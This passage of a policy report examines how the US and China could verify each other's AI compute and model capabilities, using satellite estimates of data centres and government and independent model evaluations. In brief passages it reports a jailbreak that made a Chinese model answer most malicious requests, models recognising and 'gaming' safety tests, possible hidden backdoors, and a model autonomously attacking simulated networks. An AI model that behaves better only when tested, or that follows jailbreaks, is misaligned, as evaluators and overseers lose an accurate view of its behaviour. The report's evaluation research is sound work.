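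The request did not need to meet the conditions on formal orders, but the companies had strong reasons to agree to it, since the American government is their largest customer. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring its Middle East images, but Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) described access in late November as only partly restored. The limits had also covered places with no American bases, including Gaza and southern Lebanon.

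Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, lists the monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme among the work that suffered from the restrictions. Rodgers and Comstock could still follow construction at Pickaxe Mountain because they used European satellites. Those satellites' images can show new roads and walls, but not whether a truck at a tunnel entrance is carrying centrifuges or cement. Very often, the sharpest commercial images would not show that either.

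Buyers who can't get American satellite images can turn to foreign suppliers. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places. In May, Washington imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies that it accused of supplying images to Iran. One of them, MizarVision, had been publishing images of American military activity. A country that wants to check both American and Chinese claims may therefore need to buy images from both countries, or pay for satellites that neither government controls.

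## Estimating the computing power of AI rivals from public data

Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips in data centres. The processing power of these chips, or compute, is probably the part of AI that most resembles a missile silo, because the sites are large and use a great deal of electricity, and few companies can make the best chips. The American research group Epoch AI estimates the compute at each site from commercial satellite images and other public records. In November 2026, it concluded that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the compute of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee.

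### Why large data centres are hard to hide

The H100, an AI chip designed by the American company Nvidia, draws 700 watts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the power use of an average American home, and the power use of a site with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city. Public satellite images already show the power lines to factories that use similar amounts of power. A government could bury the lines, but satellite images would probably show the digging.

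The supply chain is narrow too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that three firms make the fast memory AI chips need. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. This concentration helps outsiders less with China's own chips, because Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, uses the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose records foreign analysts can't inspect.

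Data centres also change much faster than silos. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a year-old figure for the largest site would be too low by a factor of more than three.

### What a count of chips leaves out

An image of a data centre does not show what its chips are used for. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. TechNode (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the company will use them to answer users' requests and has no plans to train new models on them. The building would look much the same if DeepSeek decided to use them for training. Knowing who owns chips may not reveal who uses them either, since companies often rent their chips to others under secret terms.

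Images also don't show improvements in software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. A limit on chips therefore allows more capable models every year, even if everyone obeys it.

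A developer can also spread one training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine a banned run on 100,000 H100s split equally among 20 data centres. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and around 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts. Even if splitting the run made it 30 percent more expensive, a government could afford it. Large sites are a good guide to what developers do openly, but a government evading a limit would have reason to avoid them.

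### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's researchers first learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases. They then look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free Sentinel-2 images are sharp enough to follow construction, but the researchers need the sharpest commercial images to count the fans on a cooling unit.

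Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model that estimates a cooling unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and width of its fans. The researchers fitted the model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They multiply that capacity by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies.

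A count at one Google building in Omaha found seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

American permits often contain useful evidence. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a company usually needs a permit to run them, and its application may list the number and size of the generators, the planned buildings and the owner. Company statements sometimes give the number of chips. If they don't, Epoch AI infers the likely type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time, then estimates the number by dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs. It gives the result in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that could perform the same number of 8-bit operations per second.

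Epoch AI estimates that its figures for computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. Where Epoch could compare the model's estimates with another value, they were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. However, the researchers had adjusted the model using the same data, so it may be less accurate for other sites. One estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken one kind of cooler for another.

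Computing capacity is harder to estimate for data centres without visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus with no central chillers, planned for up to 800 megawatts. If Chinese builders widely adopt such designs, outsiders will need new ways to estimate the capacity of their data centres.

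### Comparing Horinger with Colossus 2

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) excluded the northern zone because its roofs had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. That left four apparently complete buildings, whose cooling equipment could support 286 megawatts of computing.

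They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured ghost images, which appear when something moves while a satellite records each colour in turn. By August 2026, three of the buildings showed such signs.

The buildings were probably not full. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent for server racks in the surrounding development zone, which leaves 170 megawatts in use at the three buildings. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales, and assumed that chips go into service four months after sale, to estimate that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the 910Cs alone would match about 80,000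 H100s.

The count for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site, begins with the chips because SpaceX described them in a filing for investors. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the filing lists two clusters of about 110,000 Nvidia processors each and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. The table compares the two sites.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | 170 MW | 946 MW |
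| Chips | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | about 440,000 Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| H100-equivalents per main chip | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| **Total H100-equivalents** | **81,000** | **1,112,000** |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 |

Horinger's estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents are 7.3 percent of the 1,112,000 given for Colossus 2. The 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between 3 and 13 percent as much compute, so even at the top of the range, Colossus 2 has almost eight times as much.

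Horinger has 18 percent as much electrical power as Colossus 2 but only 7 percent as much computing power, because its chips do less than half as much work per megawatt. Analysts can estimate the 18 percent from an image of cooling towers, but to estimate the 7 percent they also need to know which chips Huawei installed.

The American figure is also uncertain because it includes 220,000 processors that the filing described as the next phase of expansion. Epoch AI concluded from the site's cooling and power equipment that SpaceXAI had installed them by June, but those checks suggested about 850 and 900 megawatts, somewhat below the 946 in the table. Without the expansion, Colossus 2 would have half as much compute and Horinger's share would be about 15 percent.

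Peak operations per second are also an imperfect measure of what a site can do. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. Developers may get less out of 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips than out of 81,000 H100s.

### Could a Chinese analyst repeat the estimate?

A researcher in Beijing could repeat much of the analysis of the buildings. European companies sell images of both sites, so the researcher would not need American suppliers, which restricted images of the Middle East in 2026 at the US government's request. The cooling formula is public, and Epoch AI publishes its calculations for Horinger. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method does not explain in detail how to analyse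 the images, and the mistake in Wisconsin suggests that this step takes some skill.

To estimate the number of chips at Colossus 2, the researcher would have to start with the same SpaceX filing. A Chinese official might suspect the company of exaggerating to impress investors, but could check its claim against the cooling equipment and gas turbines. At Horinger, the chip estimate depends on American guesses about Huawei's sales. Cottier and Bye use a figure of about 1.5 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026. SemiAnalysis, an American research company, put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, or 1.3 million in total. The two estimates are reasonably close, but that is weak confirmation if they draw on the same sources, as published warhead estimates often do.

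Huawei knows the true number, and the Chinese government could presumably find it out and check the American estimate against it, as Soviet officers could in SALT. A Chinese academic without access to Huawei's records could make little better an estimate than an American one. Local sources may help a little. For example, Epoch AI learned from a local government announcement that the fourth building at Horinger had passed a completion check in September.

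### Counting China's computing power

The closest official Chinese figures are national totals. According to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a national programme called Eastern Data, Western Compute aimed to raise the country's capacity to 300 exaflops by 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. The target is measured in 32-bit operations, while Epoch AI counts 8-bit ones, which AI chips perform much faster.

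If the target had meant 8-bit operations, it would equal about 150,000 H100s, less than twice Horinger's capacity. But an H100 performs roughly 30 times as many 8-bit operations as 32-bit ones, so a 32-bit target would equal about 4.5 million H100s if they supplied all the capacity. The true conversion depends on which chips China has, which can't be determined from the total.

Hanso also reports that China had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres in 2023. These do many kinds of work besides AI, so their number is not enough to determine how much AI compute they contain.

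Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) write in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published figures for China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Most of the primary sources are in Chinese, and the largest tenant files no annual report with American regulators. Their own count for SemiAnalysis finds over 24 gigawatts across more than 1,000 facilities, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data, so a government that subscribes cannot assume that its rival has seen the same figures.

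Depending on what analysts compare, China can look far behind or much closer.

| Comparison | Chinese figure as a share of the American one |
|---|---|
| AI compute produced by Huawei and Nvidia | about 4% |
| Compute at Horinger and Colossus 2 | about 7% |
| Power capacity of all data centres | about 43% |

The first row comes from *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), which estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. This estimate leaves out the Nvidia chips that China buys or smuggles. The last row includes ordinary data centres that run websites and store files. None of the three rows fully compares the two countries' AI compute.

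People on the Chinese side seem to accept that they are behind the US in computing power. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that Chinese technology leaders were playing down expectations in the AI race. However, it is much harder to agree on the size of the gap than to accept that it exists.

### Reasons to publish, and the case against

Epoch AI started its database of frontier AI data centers to help the public, researchers, policymakers and investors understand the building boom, saying that the sites' true capacity had been opaque. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites. The database now covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, and most of its sites are still in the United States. Openness therefore helps Beijing at least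 as much as Washington, since Chinese officials can find far better documentation of American sites than Americans can of Chinese ones.

Some analysts want the data for national advantage. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs to know how China uses its chips in order to enforce export controls. It offers a public estimate in case the government lacks a credible secret one. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want to halt the race to superintelligence, recommend that both governments start tracking chips and making limited declarations well before they negotiate an agreement.

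The main objection is that each side can also use these figures to see how far ahead or behind it is. They already appear in arguments for keeping China behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* contends that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's output, and that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028. A Chinese official who reads this has good reason to invest in domestic chips and little reason to think that Washington wants a mutual limit.

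In the models discussed earlier, information about who is ahead is most dangerous when rivals are close. The 14-fold gap between the largest sites may be less reassuring than it looks, because Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier of the race in AI models. This suggests that the hardware gap greatly overstates the gap in what the two countries can build.

The two governments probably learn less from the published figures than everyone else does. Beijing can ask Huawei about its output and read Nvidia's financial reports, and Washington has its own satellites and spies. Public estimates may still change policy by giving legislators and lobbyists numbers to use.

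A list of sites could also help an attacker. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a situation in which countries hold back because each can see and sabotage the other's AI projects. They worry that this situation could escalate, and that it would be stable only while both sides could see each other's projects clearly. The location of a campus the size of Colossus 2 is hardly a secret, so a public database adds little to the risk of an attack, though details of the campus's power supply might add more.

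### A baseline for an agreement

Suppose the two governments agreed to cap each site at 100,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate for Horinger is 81,000, but the confidence interval extends to 141,000, so a public count could not show whether Huawei was complying. It could show that Colossus 2 was more than ten times over the limit. Public data is much better for establishing such large differences than for checking compliance with a limit.

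Negotiators could reduce the uncertainty with a counting rule like the one SALT II used for missiles with several warheads. The rule could treat each data centre as if it held the most efficient chips available. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, Horinger's 170 megawatts would count as about 200,000 H100-equivalents, almost two and a half times the current estimate. Both sides could apply the rule without entering the data centres, but China would have good reason to reject it while its chips remained less efficient. A limit in megawatts would be simpler, but it would let the country with better chips have more compute.

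The agreement would also need a count of chips at undiscovered sites. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden stocks only once, at the start of an agreement. They cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in a general category for China and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Knowing who bought a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 to a million H100s have probably been smuggled into China.

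Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but the strictest proposals would require finding much smaller ones. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit they calculate 10,000 H100s could reach in 1.2 days and 1,000 H100s in 12 days. They rate satellites as only somewhat useful for finding the smaller cluster, and would monitor anything above 16 H100-equivalents. No public database is close to that detailed.

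In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite images and open-source information as supplements to stronger methods. They distinguish checking declared uses of compute from finding undeclared ones, and public counts help mainly with the second. For the first, they propose security features in chips, devices that monitor the traffic between them, and sensors that measure their power use. They also propose protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence. They expect that a determined government could evade the technical methods until researchers have improved them considerably.

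Until such devices are ready, inspectors would need access to the buildings. Scher and colleagues propose inspecting every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of an agreement, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The first teams could use public images to locate the sites. They would still have to count the chips, check that none were leaving and find out what the chips were running, which is the information a company or government would most want to protect.

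## Whether one rival believes AI tests run by the other

Testing a finished model is a more direct way to learn what a country has built than counting its chips, which shows what it could build. Since September 2025, a US government centre has published tests of leading Chinese models and found most of them well behind the best American ones. Beijing has reason to doubt these results because they come from its rival.

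### Why a tester's interests matter

People discount a claim if the speaker would probably have made it even if it were false. Suppose a reader in Beijing thinks a new Chinese model is equally likely to be far behind the American frontier or close to it. A partisan American tester reports "far behind" 95 percent of the time when that is true and 60 percent of the time when it is false. By Bayes' rule, this report should raise the reader's probability that the model is far behind only from 50 to 61 percent. But if the same tester reports that the model is close, the reader should be 89 percent sure that it is. The same report from a neutral tester who is right nine times out of ten should make the reader only slightly more sure, at 90 percent.

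This is why an admission against interest can persuade a rival. But the rival has to know what the interest is, and Americans want different things from these tests. An official defending current policy may prefer to report a large American lead, while a legislator who wants tighter controls may prefer to report that China is catching up. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), for example, warned in November that risks were growing as Chinese models became more capable.

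The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a biased mediator can be easier to believe than a neutral one. In his model, a state does not know whether its opponent would fight or give way. A mediator who only wants to prevent war would warn that the opponent will fight even if that were false, because the warning might persuade the state to concede. The state therefore ignores the warning. A mediator who shares the state's interests would not want it to concede needlessly, so the state can believe the same warning from this mediator.

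If the argument carries over to AI, a Chinese laboratory that wants China to succeed would be the best messenger to tell Beijing that a model is too dangerous to build. A neutral body known to favour a pause might be less convincing. But Washington would have little reason to believe the Chinese laboratory when it reported that China was keeping to a limit. Kydd's later work also found that biased mediators are bad at building trust between opponents.

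### The American tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government has since renamed, is part of NIST, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's tasks include assessing "U.S. and adversary" systems and working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. A Chinese official who suspected the center's tests of bias could easily cite these tasks as a motive.

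NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the first of these tests, from September 2025. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model then answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

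The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed that "American AI dominates". Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that the comparison did not cover DeepSeek's new V3.2. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* (2025) noted that it also left out Grok, an American model known to have generated misinformation. Grok's absence mattered because CAISI had also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones.

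Beijing was unlikely to accept that last measure, and including it probably made the rest easier to dismiss. CAISI used a version of it again in December 2025 on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. The next three reports, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, covered capabilities, cost and security.

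They also contain several findings that an American agency had no obvious reason to invent. In 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) at its release. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried could hijack the model and turn it against its user.

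### Two verdicts on DeepSeek V4

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table gives CAISI's scores in percent, with three mathematics contests averaged into one row.

| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
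| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Partly | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Mathematics contests | Yes | 98 | 94 | 96 |

V4 is 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on the first three benchmarks. It is slightly ahead on average on the other six, counting each contest separately. DeepSeek's claim to match Opus 4.6 therefore holds on two-thirds of CAISI's own benchmarks.

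To combine the scores, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). CAISI chose the values that best fit all the results. On its scale, each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, V4 would succeed about 25 percent of the time.

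The size of the gap also depends on how CAISI weighted the benchmarks. It gave five subjects equal weight and divided each subject's weight equally among its benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning benchmark, and CTF-Archive-Diamond was the only hacking benchmark V4 was tested on, so each would get a full subject's weight, while three mathematics benchmarks would share one. Under this rule, the three benchmarks on which V4 did worst would carry half the total weight. The rule is defensible because it keeps three similar mathematics contests from dominating the result, but another reasonable weighting would have shown a smaller gap.

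Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, made a similar criticism. They noted that CAISI ran V4 on only some of the hacking tasks and extrapolated the rest. They also thought its test set-up was too simple, because developers train models to work inside coding tools that CAISI did not use. Brand and Lambert disagree with each other about how far ahead the closed American models are, which makes it harder to attribute their criticism to loyalty. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and noted that an independent index showed a steady gap while CAISI showed a widening one.

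CAISI has good answers to some of this. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up less likely. It also had a good reason to use private tasks. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and their models then score higher on those questions than on new problems of the same kind.

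But a Chinese reader who suspects that PortBench favours American models cannot inspect its tasks. If CAISI published them, future models could train on them. The secrecy that gives Washington confidence in the result also prevents Beijing from checking it. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar argument over method when they measured Soviet nuclear tests, but disclosing the method could not change how the rock in Kazakhstan behaved.

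### Responses and tests from China

The Chinese government's complaints about how Washington treats Chinese AI companies have mostly not been about test scores. In March 2025, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected after reports that Commerce Department bureaus had banned DeepSeek on government devices (Zhou, 2025, *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*). In 2026, American officials accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused Washington of stigmatising Chinese companies on fabricated grounds. The foreign ministry replied similarly to an American intelligence advisory, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

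Chinese media are less consistent. In September 2026, Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) carried a translation of a report by an American think tank, the Center for a New American Security, which estimated that Chinese AI was 3 to 12 months behind. The introduction warned readers that the report did not represent objective fact, but the headline presented it as a rare admission by American hawks that they were losing ground. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) repeated Stanford University's estimate of a 2.7 percent gap between the best models, under a headline that would have pleased most Chinese readers.

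Chinese institutes also test American models. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covered models from both countries. It sorted them into green, yellow and red zones for several kinds of danger. No model reached a red zone, and none reached the yellow zone for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, has published comparisons of Chinese and Western models on similar risks since November 2025.

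These results are hard to compare with CAISI's, even for similar models. CAISI ranked models by how many tasks they solved, while the Shanghai laboratory tested whether each had crossed a danger threshold. Two models can both be below the threshold even if one is much better than the other. Threshold results may be more useful for an agreement, because they concern a danger that both countries face and do not show who is ahead. But the Shanghai results are out of date. In July 2026, the British and American institutes found that Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended simulated company network by itself.

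Models on both sides can also recognise when someone is testing them, and may then behave better than usual. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. This is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of capability, since a model cannot fake a correct proof or a working program. Rivals may therefore find it easier to agree on what a model can do than on whether it is safe.

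### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure from outside government comes from METR, a donor-funded non-profit in Berkeley, California, founded by Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher. METR has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to their models and computing credits.

METR times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. A one-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works.

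In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that AI models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models had since reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that pace, when the leading country had a horizon of 27 hours, a country four months behind would have one of about 12 and a half hours, and a country eight months behind would have one of just under six. Two states that disagree by a few months about the lag would therefore disagree widely about what the rival's models can do.

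METR has published much less about Chinese models. According to a reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?*, a statistical analysis of 17 benchmarks, METR's result for Moonshot's Kimi K2 was 58 minutes, about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an American model more than eight months older. METR runs Chinese models through outside hosting companies that do not keep the data, so that nobody sees its private tasks. According to the analysis, these hosts sometimes run the models slightly worse than the developers do, which would make the gap look larger.

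METR's independence from AI companies should make it more credible to an American reader who distrusts those companies. It does less to reassure a Chinese official who worries about American institutions. But METR's main message is that AI is improving fast and becoming hard to measure, which is not an obvious attempt to make either country look good.

### How many months behind?

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch AI separately finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds different gaps on public and private benchmarks. Its results for Chinese open-weight models alone are almost the same from mid-2024 onwards.

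| Comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 and the American frontier, by CAISI's measure | about 8 |
| Best Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 |
| Best open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Open-weight and closed models on public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Open-weight and closed models on private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The last two rows probably explain much of the disagreement. The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that developers of open-weight models train more heavily for the public ones, which supports CAISI's use of private tasks. But American companies have more access to some private benchmarks than Chinese companies do. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and can see most of them. When an American company's model is tested on ARC-AGI, the puzzles pass through that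 company's servers, while Chinese open-weight models usually run on somebody else's. Any leak would therefore tend to raise American scores and exaggerate the gap.

Analysts must also choose how to convert scores into months. Suppose American models scored 700 in January and 800 in May, and a Chinese model scores 750 in October. The gap is five months measured from the American model just above it, nine months from the one just below, and seven months from a straight line between the two. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes these three options and prefers fitting a smooth line. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that any single number hides which abilities it covers.

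A lag in months also can't be compared with a gap in percent. When the best models score above 90 percent on a benchmark, two of them can be months apart yet differ by only two or three points. Stanford's 2.7 percent gap and CAISI's eight-month lag could both be accurate.

This leaves plenty of room to choose a convenient figure. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that China was closing the gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, took V4 as evidence that the American lead was holding and that export controls on chips were working. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that if Beijing accepted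 the American measurement, Washington would use it to justify more controls.

Still, nearly all of these estimates put China between a few months and a year behind. That range may be narrow enough for planning an agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a lead of around seven months when working out what the parties to a treaty would want. But the range is too wide for a rule that takes effect when the gap reaches six months.

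### Who can rerun the tests?

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Anyone with enough chips can do the same and check CAISI's scores on every public benchmark. Z.ai's staff know what the model can do, and they know that CAISI can find out. The weights of that one model are closer to public evidence than anything the superpowers exchanged about their missiles.

The American half of the comparison is harder to check from China. CAISI reached the American models through cloud services, and for the capability tests it used versions that the public cannot get, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. A laboratory in Beijing that found a way to use the public version anyway might see it refuse the hacking tasks that CAISI's version completed.

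The test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how lopsided this can be. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent and never gained full control of the target. The strongest American models gained full control on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the American models' average score as 76.2 percent and notes that the institutes did not name the models.

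In a second test, the models had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished in one attempt out of ten, while the best American models reached step 28.5. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released K3's weights soon afterwards. A Chinese laboratory can now check the 32 percent figure but not the 76.2 percent figure, because it does not know which models produced the second one and could not get the same versions if it did.

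Washington can learn a good deal about China's published models, while Beijing has to rely on American reports about American models. The most capable American models are often unreleased, so outsiders cannot rerun the tests on them. Beijing may learn more through spies, but that would not be public evidence.

The asymmetry is limited because some Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are also closed, and a company that publishes one model may be keeping a better one private. Testers can also miss things even when a model's weights are published. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and testers who run a model on a thousand tasks could still overlook a backdoor triggered only by one rare phrase.

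The openness may not last either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published its next model's scores in August 2026 but withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined it. That was a sensible precaution for a model with strong hacking skills. If such delays grow as models become more dangerous, outsiders will have the least evidence about the most dangerous models.

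### Could better testing persuade both sides?

Publishing test code is the easiest remedy, and some of it is already public. CAISI tested K3's hacking ability with ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Z.ai chose to report GLM-5.3's score on the same test. A Chinese company and an American government agency therefore used the same measure of a dangerous ability without any agreement between their governments.

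Results can differ even when the code is public. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21 percent on ExploitBench in its own assessment and 24 percent in the joint report on K3 later that month. The three-point difference is small compared with the gap between K3 and the American models, but it would matter if a treaty set a threshold at 22 percent. Test settings can change scores more. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics questions, and without it GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower. An unfriendly tester could have left out the prompt and reported an accurate but misleading score.

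Private benchmarks need a different solution. A tester could publish a digital fingerprint of the tasks before using them and release the tasks a year later, when they are no longer much use. Rivals could then confirm that nobody had changed the test and judge whether it had been fair. At the current pace of progress, the model would be obsolete by then, but a tester who expected the check would have less reason to cheat.

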